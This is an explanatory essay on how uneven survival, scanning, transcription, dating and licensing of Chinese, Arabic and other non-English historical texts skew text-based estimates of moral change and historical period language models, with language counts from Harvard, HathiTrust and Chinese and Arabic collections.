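# Unequal digitization of non-Western historical archives and its effect on models of moral change

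## How archives become models of moral change

Old texts are the main evidence of how moral values have changed. Historians, psychologists and computer scientists now use software to track how writers in each period described a practice such as slavery or divorce, across more text than anyone could read. They treat shifts in these descriptions as signs of what a society approved or condemned. Most of the historical text that such software can use is in English or another European language. Chinese, Arabic, Indic and African writers also left large bodies of text, but much of it exists only on paper or as photographs of pages.

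The apparent moral history of humanity may be only the history of people who published in English. The severity of this problem depends on the steps between a written page and a trained model. *Digitization* here means all the steps that turn a physical page into usable text: scanning, transcription, dating and release.

### Moral trajectories and their uses

A moral trajectory is a series of estimates, one for each period, of what a society valued or judged right and wrong. For example, *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) traced the word "slavery" through two centuries of English books. The method represents each word in each period as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers then measured whether "slavery" was closer to words for virtue or words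 for vice. It was on the border between the two in the 1800s, moved toward vice around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War, and was in the middle of the vice words by 2000.

The series tracks the words that appeared near "slavery" in English books, so it doesn't necessarily show English-speaking society as a whole coming to condemn slavery. Enslaved people in 1800 presumably didn't consider slavery morally borderline, but very few of them could publish a book.

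Researchers want such series because other methods cannot reach back far enough. Psychologists can observe people forming moral views about vegetarianism in a laboratory, but as Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) note in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, opposition to slavery and duelling formed too long ago for that. In *The Moral Values of Congress*, Burnett and Atari (2026) scored 150 years of US congressional speech and a large body of newspapers for moral language. They found that changes in the newspapers came before similar changes in Congress.

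Other researchers build *period models*. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a large collection of it, and a period model is trained on, or adapted to, text from before a given year or from a single century. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that no instruction will make an ordinary model reason reliably like someone in 1913, because its training text covers later events and what it learned from that text can't be removed by instruction.

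Some researchers are also motivated by the risk that AI could contribute to *value lock-in*, the lasting entrenchment of one period's values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry about a feedback loop in which developers train AI on present-day text and present-day people's preferences, the AI influences its users' opinions, and those opinions feed into later training. This could entrench a moral blind spot. For example, an AI trained in 1800 on the English books of the day might have gone on treating slavery as debatable.

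Their proposed remedy is *progress alignment*: training AI to follow or anticipate moral change instead of fixing present values. In their formal version, society has a value state sₙ at each time step, the AI takes an action aₙ, and a function T gives the probabilities of the next state:

sₙ₊₁ ∼ T(· | sₙ, aₙ)

Nobody can observe T directly, so Qiu and colleagues want to learn about it from historical text. The formula has a single s for human values. If nearly all the text is English, s describes the values of people who wrote in English, and a system that extrapolates from it will predict everyone's future values from those writers' past values.

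### One text on its way to a model

Suppose that in 1830 a jurist in a West African town writes an opinion, in Arabic, on whether a trader may lawfully sell a captive. Anyone studying how judgements of slavery changed outside Europe and America would want a model to learn from it, but the opinion can be lost at many points before it reaches the model. Most of the measurements below come from English and other European text, where scholars have unusually complete lists of what once existed, so they probably describe better conditions than this opinion would face.

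*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that surviving collections over-represent literate and institutionally connected people. For example, a jurist could write and was asked for written rulings, while a captive most likely left no text. Each later step from archive to model can compound this bias.

After a document is written, it has to survive. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates the losses of medieval heroic and chivalric fiction in six European languages, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. If many works survive in only one manuscript and few survive in two, many others probably survive in none. The number of lost works is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of works known from one manuscript and f₂ the number known from two. With f₁ = 326 and f₂ = 143, that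 gives about 372 lost works beside the 799 that survive, a survival rate of 68%. Only about 9% of the manuscripts survive. Both rates are upper bounds, because the method estimates the minimum number lost.

A text can also survive without anyone knowing. Kestemont and colleagues distinguish destroyed documents from those that nobody has yet recovered, for instance because a library catalogued them poorly. If the jurist's opinion lies unlisted in a family's chest, the people running a scanning programme won't know to ask for it.

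Scanning of English books is fairly close to complete, but some kinds of books are still scanned more often than others. In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2020) searched four major digital libraries for scans of the first editions of 126 novels, made up of every novel first published in the British Isles in 1838 and a random sample from 1836. They found 106, or 84%. Conditions were close to ideal, because publishers had to deposit copies of new books in certain libraries, and two of those libraries joined the mass scanning projects. Yet the rate was 95% for men's multivolume novels and 68% for women's single-volume novels (19 of 28, so the second figure is rough).

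Digitization crews mostly scanned whole shelves, so Riddell and Bassett suspect that libraries' older collecting habits explain much of the gap. Libraries may have preferred the multivolume format, which carried prestige. Crews also tended to skip special collections, where a library would normally keep a manuscript like the jurist's.

*How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analysing text as social data, recommends asking why a library digitized certain newspapers and not others. *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) partly answers that question for the British Newspaper Archive, a large public-private partnership. Early programmes favoured openly Conservative and Liberal papers over neutral ones, and private partners could often select material themselves, by criteria that outsiders do not know.

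Before a language model can train on a scanned document as text, people must type out the words or software must convert the image into characters. Optical character recognition (OCR) does this for print, and handwritten text recognition (HTR) does it for manuscripts. The standard measure of accuracy is the *character error rate*, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the transcription, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. For example, eighteenth-century English printers used a long s that looks like an f. If software reads "slavery" as "flavery", it makes one substitution in seven characters, an error rate of 14% for that word, and a search for "slavery" will miss it.

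A low error rate can hide other failures. Software may read every line of a newspaper correctly but run neighbouring columns together, which a line-by-line score will miss. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) finds that benchmarks under-represent Black newspapers, and links this partly to measures that ignore layout.

Poor transcription makes a model much less capable. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a period model trained on English text from before 1931. In controlled experiments with the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition systems make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into old pages, which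 is arguably worse for a historical model than ordinary OCR errors.

A trajectory also needs dates. If the jurist's sheet carries no year, a researcher cannot safely count it towards the 1830s. Riddell and Bassett observe that nineteenth-century titles without a reliable date are fairly common even in English. Modern documents with wrong dates, and old ones with later introductions or footnotes, can also bring later knowledge into a period model. Talkie, for example, can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, after the period the model is meant to represent.

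A language model's training cutoff marks only the latest date of its texts, so a model trained on many decades of writing is a poor guide to any single year. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes talkie as a mixture of ideas from across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, with 1930 as only the upper limit.

Legal permission is the next constraint. Levine and colleagues used no texts from after 1930 because of US copyright. Old material can also be restricted, because companies' contracts to scan public collections often limit reuse.

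Someone then has to choose which texts go into a corpus. Levine and colleagues kept mainly to English because checking the data requires close familiarity with the sources, and they are native English speakers. They call expanding to other languages a high priority. Their reason is sensible, but the choice would have excluded the jurist's opinion even if the text had passed every earlier step.

Last, the model has to learn something from the text. Models read text as *tokens*, which are often pieces of words. The corpus used to train talkie had 260 billion of them. In ordinary training every token counts about equally, and a thousand-token legal opinion would make up less than a hundred-millionth of that corpus.

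The losses multiply from step to step. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the seven steps from survival to selection keeps 90% of one tradition's remaining text and 70% of another's. After all seven, about 48% of the first tradition's text would be left and about 8% of the second's, a nearly sixfold gap produced by moderate inequality at each step.

### Three senses of "digitized"

A library that says it has digitized a collection may have only page images, called *scanned text*, or it may have *transcribed text*, which consists of characters that a program can read. Anyone may be able to download the transcribed text, or it may be available only by subscription or through a search box that displays a few lines at a time.

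Three imaginary traditions show how much the choice of sense matters:

| Tradition | Pages with images | Pages transcribed | Transcribed pages open to download |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: manuscripts, photographed but mostly untranscribed | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| B: newspapers in a commercial database | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| C: classics that scholars typed and released | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

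A leads in images, B in transcription, and C in open text. A heritage body that counts images would rate A the most successful, though a developer could train a model on very little of it.

Real collections show the same pattern. The British Newspaper Archive holds more than 92 million pages and about 150 billion words, according to Beelen and colleagues, so it ranks high in the first two senses. It ranks much lower in the third because of legal and contractual limits on reuse. It also covers less than 20% of the newspapers in the British Library. Nobody seems to have published a ranking of the world's written traditions in all three senses, and the available counts mix titles, pages, words and tokens, so comparing them requires care.

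### What full digitization would leave in place

Digitization bias is the part of the imbalance that would disappear if every surviving page in every language were available as accurate, dated, open text. The rest comes from who could write, whose writing got published, and what later generations kept.

Beelen and colleagues compare historical newspaper collections to Russian dolls because the researcher's sample sits inside several layers, each a step further from past society. Digitizing every surviving issue would remove one or two layers, but the newspapers would still reflect the politics and economic interests of their owners, editors and advertisers. Similarly, a complete release of West African legal manuscripts would greatly improve the record of what jurists thought about slavery but add little about what captives thought. Digitization would add least to the record of cultures that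 passed on moral teaching mainly by word of mouth.

Money, software and legal agreements can reduce digitization bias. Researchers can sometimes address the older kind of bias by looking for court testimony or recorded oral tradition, but often they can only make narrower claims. Yakura and colleagues do this by describing a period model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, which is not the same as what people in 1930 believed.

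Readers may not distinguish between the two. In the same team's experiment with 240 British and American participants, those who interacted with talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Ratings in the comparison group, which used a present-day model, fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The experiment suggests that people revise their view of the past after using such a model, regardless of what its archive left out, but it cannot show whether the new view was more accurate.

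### "European" and "non-Western" are coarse labels

Survival rates vary widely even within Europe. Kestemont and colleagues estimate that 81% of medieval Irish heroic and chivalric works survive, compared with 54% of French, 49% of Dutch and 39% of English ones. English has the lowest survival rate of the six languages they studied but is by far the best represented in today's training text, so the traditions that lost the most works need not be the least digitized.

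The digital advantage of "European" text is largely an advantage of English. In the books that Qiu and colleagues drew from the Internet Archive, a large digital library, English makes up 94.6%, German 1.7% and French 0.8%. If even German and French make up so little of the collection, a model trained on it will learn next to nothing from Irish or Icelandic texts. The English collection also has gaps, as the Black newspapers show.

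The term "non-Western" groups Chinese, which has a long history of printing and state record-keeping, with West African manuscripts in family libraries and languages that people seldom wrote down before the twentieth century. Too few scans, poor text recognition and a lack of written sources can all produce the same small number in a table of languages, but only the first two are problems of digitization.

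## Language counts in large digital libraries

Several libraries that took part in mass scanning have published language counts, and Harvard's are among the most detailed. Google began scanning Harvard's books in 2006 for Google Books, its project to digitize the holdings of large research libraries. In June 2025 Harvard released the text of 983,004 of these volumes, about 242 billion tokens, under a noncommercial licence. The release leaves out volumes without text and volumes that may still be in copyright. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes the dataset and gives language counts for the whole collection of 1,075,899 volumes.

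### Harvard's million volumes

Cargnelutti and colleagues counted volumes by the language listed in Harvard's catalogue. They also ran language-detection software on the text and counted the tokens in each language. Dashes mark languages missing from their published list of the languages with the most tokens.

| Language | Volumes in catalogue | Share of volumes | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
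|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 506,900 | 47.11% | 105.9 | 43.83% |
| German | 157,745 | 14.66% | 41.8 | 17.30% |
| French | 134,854 | 12.53% | 33.9 | 14.01% |
| Latin | 21,102 | 1.96% | 7.7 | 3.19% |
| Russian | 15,359 | 1.43% | 5.0 | 2.05% |
| Hebrew | 6,669 | 0.62% | 2.4 | 0.98% |
| Chinese | 6,086 | 0.57% | 2.0 | 0.82% |
| Arabic | 3,337 | 0.31% | 0.8 | 0.33% |
| Icelandic | 2,340 | 0.22% | — | — |
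| Japanese | 1,850 | 0.17% | 0.8 | 0.32% |
| Welsh | 1,678 | 0.16% | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| Ottoman Turkish | 1,150 | 0.11% | — | — |

English, German and French make up about three quarters of the collection by either measure. Chinese, Arabic and Ottoman Turkish together make up just under 1% of the volumes. No Indic or sub-Saharan African language reaches the catalogue's top 30, which ends with Serbian at 848 volumes. Bengali, Tamil and Swahili therefore have at most 848 volumes each, about half as many as Welsh.

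The ranking by detected language is slightly different, with Sanskrit 25th at 1,046 volumes. Some of these may be bilingual editions that librarians catalogued under another language.

Language-identification software is least reliable for small languages. The token list includes 539 million tokens of Nigerian Pidgin, but most of this is probably misread English. It also has 652 million tokens of Interlingua, an artificial language published in 1951, although most of the collection's dated books come from 1820 to 1920. There is so much English that mislabeling only 1% of it adds about a billion tokens to other languages, which is more than all the Arabic in the collection.

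Downie (2023), in *Big Data Use in the Humanities and Social Sciences*, reports a similar problem in a larger library. Researchers examined 400 pages that software had labelled Japanese but the library catalogue had not, and found that only one was in Japanese. They had deliberately picked difficult cases, so the usual error rate is presumably much lower.

Detection errors can also hide a language. Ottoman Turkish is among the top 30 languages in the catalogue but not among the top 30 detected by software. Dari, a form of Persian, is in the detected top 30 with 1,201 volumes, although Persian is not in the catalogue's top 30. The software probably misidentified some of the Ottoman Turkish as Persian because it was written in Arabic script. Anyone who selected texts by detected language could miss much of what the Ottoman Empire's officials and writers produced.

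Tracing a moral trajectory requires enough text from each period, and languages with few volumes have little text per decade. Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable date for 68% of the volumes, and fewer than 2% of the dated ones come from before 1800. If the Arabic volumes are distributed over time like the rest, there are about 200 for each decade from 1820 to 1920, compared with about 30,000 in English. Keeping only works on law, religion and philosophy would leave perhaps 50 Arabic volumes per decade.

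### Counting across scripts

English outnumbers Chinese by 83 to 1 in volumes but only 53 to 1 in tokens. The difference may be partly because the Chinese volumes are longer, but it also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Different models use different tokenizers. Harvard's collection comes to 248 billion tokens with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 312 billion with that of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral.

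Tokenizers also split some scripts into smaller pieces than others, as Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) note in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*. This is partly because tokenizer developers had more training text in some languages. A Chinese passage can therefore take more tokens than its English translation for the same information.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues describe a new version of the Harvard dataset, released in August 2026. Their software removed page numbers and running headers, set aside material such as title pages and indexes, and divided the remaining text into 1.39 billion paragraphs. Each is a group of about five sentences on one subject and may not match a paragraph on the printed page.

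| Language | Paragraphs (millions) | Share of paragraphs |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 732.2 | 52.52% |
| German | 221.3 | 15.88% |
| French | 174.3 | 12.50% |
| Latin | 51.6 | 3.70% |
| Italian | 42.3 | 3.03% |
| Spanish | 23.5 | 1.68% |
| Russian | 21.8 | 1.56% |
| Dutch | 15.6 | 1.12% |
| Greek | 13.7 | 0.98% |
| Danish | 13.1 | 0.94% |

Chinese and Arabic are outside the top ten, so each has less than 0.94% of the paragraphs.

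The English share depends on the unit counted. In the 2026 version, volumes mainly in English are 49.6% of the total and hold about 50% of the characters, and English has 52.5% of the paragraphs. In the 2025 token count, its share was 43.8%. Some English text had been mislabeled, for example as Scots, but the main reason for the lower share is probably that tokenizers use fewer tokens per word for English than for most other languages. Token counts therefore tend to understate the imbalance.

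Reprints, by contrast, raise the English share. Lowry-Duda and colleagues marked about 8% of English paragraphs as near-copies of paragraphs elsewhere in the collection, compared with 2.4% for German and 0.6% for Russian. Dropping the extra copies would lower the English share of paragraphs from 52.5% to about 51%.

Words are no better as a common unit. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so its word count depends on the software that splits it. HathiTrust Research Center's *About the Collection* warns that one of its main datasets handles Chinese, Japanese and Korean badly for this reason. Counting bytes, the units in which computers store text, doesn't require splitting it into words, but the count still depends on the script. In the most common encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character usually three. Volumes are also inconsistent, because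 a volume is whatever a library digitized and catalogued as one object. It may be a novel, a single magazine issue or several issues bound together, and a traditional Chinese work may consist of many thin booklets that different libraries bind differently.

These problems make it hard to rank small languages or to trust a two-to-one difference. They could not plausibly explain a gap of 50 to 1, let alone the gap between English and Arabic, which is more than 130 to 1 in both volumes and tokens.

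Languages with equal token counts could still differ in how usable their text is. For the 2025 release, the Harvard team cleaned up the layout only of text in the five largest languages, all of them European. The 2026 version extends this cleaning to all of its roughly 250 languages. Persian and Arabic were among the languages that improved most on a rough measure of how efficiently a tokenizer can encode the text. However, the software removed an average of 347 header and footer lines per English book but only eight per Chinese book. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found that it identifies these lines less accurately in languages with vertical text.

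### HathiTrust and the corpora that developers build

Harvard is one of many contributors to HathiTrust, a digital library that American research libraries founded in 2008 to hold their copies of scanned books. HathiTrust held more than 19 million volumes by 2025, according to California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Membership and Infrastructure*. HathiTrust's *About the Collection* lists English as the most common language, at 51% of titles, followed by German, French, Spanish and Russian.

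That page gives no shares for Chinese or Arabic, but older figures allow a rough estimate. At its tenth anniversary, HathiTrust (2018) ranked Portuguese ninth, with 208,277 volumes or 1.27% of the collection. A chart in Downie's slides lists the ten largest languages as of 2018, apparently in order of size, with Chinese above Portuguese and Arabic just below it. Chinese therefore probably had more than 1.27% of the collection, and Arabic probably had less. That would make the Chinese share at least twice what it is at Harvard.

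African languages are scarce in HathiTrust. Schmidt (2020), in *Starting to Text Mine the Digitized Library with HathiTrust Features*, counted 1,596 volumes in Hausa and 33,000 in Danish. Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, has many times as many speakers as Danish. HathiTrust had about 16 million volumes at the time, so about one in ten thousand was in Hausa.

According to California Digital Library, users in the United States can read roughly 38% of the library and users elsewhere can read 24%, because copyright rules differ between countries. A historian in Lagos or Delhi can therefore read fewer of these books than one in Chicago, including fewer books from Nigeria or India.

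Some training corpora, such as the Internet Archive books that Qiu and colleagues used, have a far higher share of English than HathiTrust. Developers' choices also affect this share. Lowry-Duda and colleagues point out that common methods for preparing training text often keep only English, which would discard half of Harvard's collection. The developers of talkie drew on the Harvard dataset and kept mainly to English.

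### What libraries bought and what Google scanned

Google scanned 95% of HathiTrust, mostly from the shelves of North American universities, so the language mix largely follows what those universities had bought. Downie says this is why the collection has many copies of many editions of Jane Austen but too little by the Black American science fiction writer Octavia Butler. HathiTrust has members outside the United States, but only one was in Japan in 2022.

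Google also made different agreements with different libraries. Sapping Attention's *What's in the Hathi Trust?* (2022), a blog post written in 2016, charts about 13 million volumes by source and year. Books from Harvard and the New York Public Library disappear after 1922, and most later volumes come from the Universities of Michigan and California. A change in which libraries supplied the books can therefore be mistaken for a change in society. The post's example is medical terms, which drop sharply in Google's word-frequency charts after 1922 because Google did not scan the later books in Harvard's medical library. The frequency of a moral term could drop for the same kind of reason.

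The year 1922 matters because of US copyright. For about twenty years, including the years when Google did much of its scanning, American law treated books published through 1922 as public domain, free for anyone to copy, while many later books remained protected. The cutoff now advances by a year each January. HathiTrust's *Featured Collections* includes a set of 78,950 volumes published in 1930, which entered the US public domain in 2026.

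At Harvard, copyright mostly limited which books were scanned, before anyone prepared a dataset. As a result, only 1.6% of the volumes in Google's Harvard collection are known to be under copyright. The number of dated volumes falls from 131,338 for the 1900s to 22,601 for the 1920s and 4,960 for the 1930s.

According to Sapping Attention, HathiTrust's books up to 1922 are basically in English, French and German, and substantial numbers of Chinese, Japanese and Russian books appear only afterwards. From about 1960, books on Asian history and literature outnumber those on American history and literature. A corpus limited to the public domain therefore omits most of the years when American libraries held more Chinese and Japanese text. For example, Chinese arguments about arranged marriage continued through the 1920s and 1930s, so such a corpus cuts them off partway.

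Judging by the charts, copyright does not seem to raise the English share. English makes up a growing percentage of HathiTrust over time, as French and Latin shrink. Harvard's collection, which mostly stops at the copyright line, is 47% English, while HathiTrust as a whole is 51%. The copyright line seems to favour older European print in general, mainly at the expense of twentieth-century Asian print. Opening every scanned book would add a lot of Chinese text but probably would not lower the English share.

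Works of the US federal government are generally free of copyright whatever their date, and nearly all are in English. Kenly and Finn (2025), in *HathiTrust*, count more than 1.4 million federal documents in the library and put the public-domain share of its holdings at about 40%. If all these documents are in the public domain, they make up nearly a fifth of the public-domain holdings. Much of the open text from the decades after 1930 is therefore official American prose, which perhaps reflects the moral views of officials but is a poor sample of anyone else's.

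Copyright also affects researchers unequally. About a fifth of the volumes Harvard released are listed as public domain only in the United States, so researchers elsewhere may need to check whether local law allows their use.

HathiTrust's *Digital Collection Strategy Working Group Background and Context* describes a 2022 survey of member libraries in which 78% of respondents said their library's strategic plan included adding under-represented material. The main obstacles were limited scanning capacity and strict technical requirements for submitting files. Even a respondent from a well-resourced library with its own programmers found the process very demanding. The survey drew 92 responses from 68 institutions, about a third of the membership, and the libraries that answered may have been more interested than those that didn't.

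A five-year grant announced in August 2026 will pay for better language labels and text quality in HathiTrust, as Vautour (2026) reports in *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books*. These improvements should make the existing Chinese and Arabic volumes easier to use, but they will not add books that the libraries never bought.

### Languages, places and authors

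A count by language does not show where a book came from. The Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy published tracts against the burning of widows in both Bengali and English from 1818. A language table would group his English tracts with books printed in London and Boston. Cargnelutti and colleagues do not count volumes by place of publication, so their tables do not show how much of the English material came from India or Africa, how much of the Spanish came from Mexico, or how much of the Portuguese came from Brazil.

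The English half of these libraries therefore contains some non-Western moral argument, and a model trained only on English could learn from it. But that argument comes mainly from people with an English education, and colonial officials and missionaries also wrote a great deal about the same societies. Downie describes a similar imbalance for Native American peoples. HathiTrust has 35,445 records under "American Indian", but non-Native authors wrote the vast majority of works about Native peoples.

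The reverse error is also possible because a volume in Chinese or Arabic may be a missionary's translation of the Bible. Researchers would need to know a book's author and place of publication, as well as its language, before treating it as evidence of a society's values.

Harvard's 6,086 Chinese volumes are what one American university acquired and Google then scanned, so they are also a poor guide to how much Chinese writing survives or how much of it is digital. Institutions in China and the Arab world have built large digital collections, which these counts do not include.

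## How much Chinese and Arabic historical text is digital

Publishers, volunteers and religious websites produced much of the Chinese and Arabic historical text that software can read, and American library counts include little of it. Harvard's collection has about 2 billion tokens of Chinese and 0.8 billion of Arabic. The Chinese Text Project, a free website, has about 5 billion characters, and the largest open Arabic corpus has 2.3 billion words. Each tradition has enough transcribed text to train a small language model, but most of the Chinese text that anyone can download lacks dates, and many Arabic works exist only in manuscript.

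### Chinese books that survive, and how many have scans

The Chinese government began a programme to protect ancient books in 2007, and the programme's census is the closest thing to a count of surviving copies. According to Keji Shenghuo's *全国古籍普查公布宋明清珍贵拓本、残本* (2021), an article in a Chongqing newspaper, the census had by then covered more than 2.7 million copies at 2,861 institutions, over 96% of the institutions thought to hold any.

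The census counts copies, so an edition of the *Analects* owned by fifty libraries is counted fifty times. Shanghai Library runs a joint catalogue with more than 600,000 records from over 1,400 institutions. After merging copies and editions of the same work, it lists about 210,000 works, according to *全球视野下的中国古籍数智化演进与未来趋势报告* (Xia, Long and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Renmin University of China. This is probably the best available estimate of how many Chinese works from before 1912 survive, although the merging may have missed some duplicates and some collections are not in the catalogue.

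By October 2024, the national census database had published 941,708 detailed records from 319 institutions, about a third of the copies that the census had covered three years earlier.

Scanning is further behind. Wang (2026), in *Ancient words reawaken as China's classics go digital*, reports that ten libraries and museums released 3,748 scanned books on 30 December 2025. This brought the main national database to 107,000 scanned copies and the nationwide total to 161,000 items, all free to read. The nationwide total is equivalent to about 6% of the copies in the census. It includes rubbings (paper impressions of stone inscriptions) and some books from foreign libraries.

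The share of distinct works with at least one scan should be much higher than 6%, because nobody needs to scan every copy of a common book, but that share doesn't seem to have been published. Individual libraries vary widely. Xia and colleagues report that the National Library in Beijing has put more than two thirds of its rare books online, while Shanghai Library has released scans of about 10,800 of its 137,000 titles, or 8%.

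Some of the newest scans would be valuable to a historian of morals, though they are page images rather than transcribed text. The December release included more than 1,400 years of inscriptions from temples and ancestral halls in Henan and Shanxi, folk songbooks from the Chaoshan region of Guangdong, and books from Harvard's Chinese library that have no surviving copy in China.

### Chinese text that software can read

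Commercial publishers own much of the most carefully edited text. *歡迎試用中華經典古籍庫* (2026), a notice from Taiwan's national research academy, Academia Sinica, describes the Zhonghua classics database, which had 2.75 billion characters at the end of 2025, all from modern printed editions. The publisher, Zhonghua Book Company (中华书局), gives a rounder figure of 3 billion characters in about 10,900 books. A rival database from Shanghai publishers has 1.2 billion characters, according to Academia Sinica's *歡迎試用:典籍整理文獻數據庫* (2026). Academia Sinica tells readers not to download either database in bulk, which rules out training a model on them without a separate agreement.

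The collections that anyone can download are smaller and rougher. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) gathered 14,934 candidate books, with 1.51 billion characters, from two open collections to train a period model on Chinese from before 1840. The collections were Daizhige, a plain-text library shared on GitHub, and Kanripo, a repository of premodern texts that Christian Wittern founded in Kyoto.

| Collection | Titles | Characters | Access | Source |
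|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Chinese Text Project | over 30,000 | 5 billion | free to read online | Xia and colleagues (2026) |
| Zhonghua classics database | about 10,900 | 2.75–3 billion | subscription | Academia Sinica (2026); Zhonghua Book Company (2025) |
| Basic Ancient Books database | 10,000 | 1.9 billion | subscription | Xia and colleagues (2026) |
| Daizhige and Kanripo | 14,934 | 1.51 billion | free to download | Liu (2026) |
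| Shanghai publishers' database | over 5,000 | 1.2 billion | subscription | Academia Sinica (2026) |

These figures can't be added up, because every collection includes many of the same classics. Even the largest has only about one title for every seven works in the Shanghai catalogue.

Dating is the main weakness of the open collections. Their files give a title and at best a dynasty. The Qing dynasty lasted from 1644 to 1912, so a dynasty label can't show when opinion turned against footbinding. Style doesn't help much either, because literary Chinese changed slowly. Liu remarks that a preface from 1890 looks no different from one written in 1790. Many files are also twentieth-century editions in which the editor's notes run on from the old text in the same style. Liu used a language model to sort the books by date and kept 12,262, which still include some later material.

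Training text is much easier to get for English period models. Liu points to TypewriterLM, which had 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, taken from scanned library books with listed publication years. Literary Chinese is terse, but even if each character carried as much meaning as two English words, 1.51 billion characters would be a small fraction of TypewriterLM's text.

Authorship of the open Chinese text is also uneven. More than a third of Liu's candidate books belong to the Buddhist and Daoist canons, but these are mostly short and contain only 12% of the characters. The Qing part is dominated by court chronicles, which official historians compiled from edicts and reports to the throne. The chronicles in Liu's corpus stop at 1820. An estimate of moral change in eighteenth-century China based on this corpus would rely heavily on what emperors and officials chose to record.

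Legal permission is a problem even for Chinese developers. Xia and colleagues list the lack of proper licences for ancient texts among the main obstacles to training models on them. The old works are long out of copyright, but a modern editor's punctuation and notes may not be. The Chinese Buddhist canon is an exception. Volunteers did most of the transcription over more than a decade, and Arnold (2022) notes in *Multilingual Research Projects* that the organisation behind the project posts the files publicly and updates them.

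### Newspapers and local records

China's ancient-book programmes cover texts only up to 1912. In the decades that followed, writers in Chinese newspapers and magazines debated free choice in marriage, women's education and parental authority. Their articles are some of the best material anywhere for studying rapid moral change, but few are available as open text.

Arnold works on Early Chinese Periodicals Online, a project that has put more than 300,000 scans from over 300 publications online for anyone to read. Several Chinese libraries have also scanned newspapers, and they often advertise "full text". Arnold found that this usually means images of whole pages, with a search that covers only authors, titles and some subject headings. In one of the largest periodical databases, very few titles had searchable text, and each of those needed its own subscription.

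Chinese newspaper pages are hard for software to read because headlines, advertisements and columns are packed together, often without separators. The alternative is to have people type out the text, for which an agency quoted Arnold's project $3 per thousand characters in the early 2010s. The 3,000 pages of a small entertainment weekly would have cost about $20,000, and the nearly 10,000 denser pages of *Jing bao*, a Shanghai tabloid, about $240,000. At those rates, typing everything in the project's 300,000 scans would cost between $2 million and $7 million, which is a lot for a university project but very little for an AI company. A commercial firm did type out *Shenbao*, the Shanghai daily that ran from 1872 to 1949, and researchers in Germany can use it through a national licensing service.

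Local archives are harder to assess. Xia and colleagues include document types ranging from oracle bones to genealogies and old maps, but they leave out administrative files such as county court records and land contracts. A tenant's or widow's complaint is most likely to survive in files like these, at least as a clerk recorded it. There seem to be no national figures for how many of these files survive or how many have been scanned.

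The national database has 6,529 local gazetteers, which are histories of a county or prefecture and often praise widows who refused to remarry. Shanghai Library has scanned about 14,600 of its 40,500 family genealogies, many of which contain rules of conduct for the clan. It also has around 250,000 rubbings of inscriptions, but its online database offers complete images of only 45. Coverage therefore varies widely even within one library, and hardly any of these local and family sources are in the open text collections.

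### Arabic manuscripts and printed books

Arabic has no census like China's. Schmidtke (2022), in *The Written Heritage of the Muslim World*, writes that there is no reliable estimate of how many manuscripts survive or how much Muslim scholars originally wrote. Her partial figures include an estimated 300,000 Islamic manuscripts in Turkish libraries and between 40,000 and 100,000 manuscripts in Yemen. A 2011 catalogue of Iranian libraries, which she also cites, lists about 400,000 in Arabic and Persian but excludes the many uncatalogued private collections.

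These three countries alone would have between 740,000 and 800,000 manuscripts. An unknown share are in Persian or Ottoman Turkish, and the sum leaves out Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, India, West Africa and the large European collections.

Counts of works are equally incomplete. The German scholar Carl Brockelmann spent half a century listing Arabic works he knew to survive, and the final version of his list, from the 1940s, has about 25,000 titles. He excluded non-Muslim authors and saw only a fraction of the catalogues that exist today. The Iraqi scholar Ismaʿil al-Baghdadi listed more than 40,000 titles but left out authors outside Sunni Islam, the larger of the religion's two main branches. Agha Buzurg al-Tihrani filled part of that gap by listing 53,510 books from the main Shiʿi tradition. These last two lists may include works that are now lost, so their totals can't be added to Brockelmann's.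 Together, the lists suggest that well over 25,000 works survive, and Schmidtke says that scholars regularly find titles they had thought lost or had never heard of.

Printing came late to the Islamic world and spread slowly. As a result, many works still exist only in manuscript, and an Arabic text usually isn't digitized unless a modern editor thought it worth printing. Several websites have large collections of printed books, including Arabic Collections Online, with 15,131 volumes, and al-Maktaba al-Waqfiyya, with some ten million pages. Libraries have also begun to scan their manuscripts, but there is no overall count. Schmidtke describes everything online, printed or handwritten, as "only the tip of the iceberg".

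### OpenITI and its dependence on Shamela

The main Arabic corpus for computational research is the Open Islamicate Texts Initiative (OpenITI), led by scholars in London, Hamburg and Maryland. KITAB, a research project at the Aga Khan University in London, contributes most of the Arabic texts. The latest version, KITAB's *OpenITI Release version 2025.1.9*, has 8,755 Arabic titles, with 2.31 billion words, and a small Persian section. OpenITI (2025) published it as an open download on 30 December 2025.

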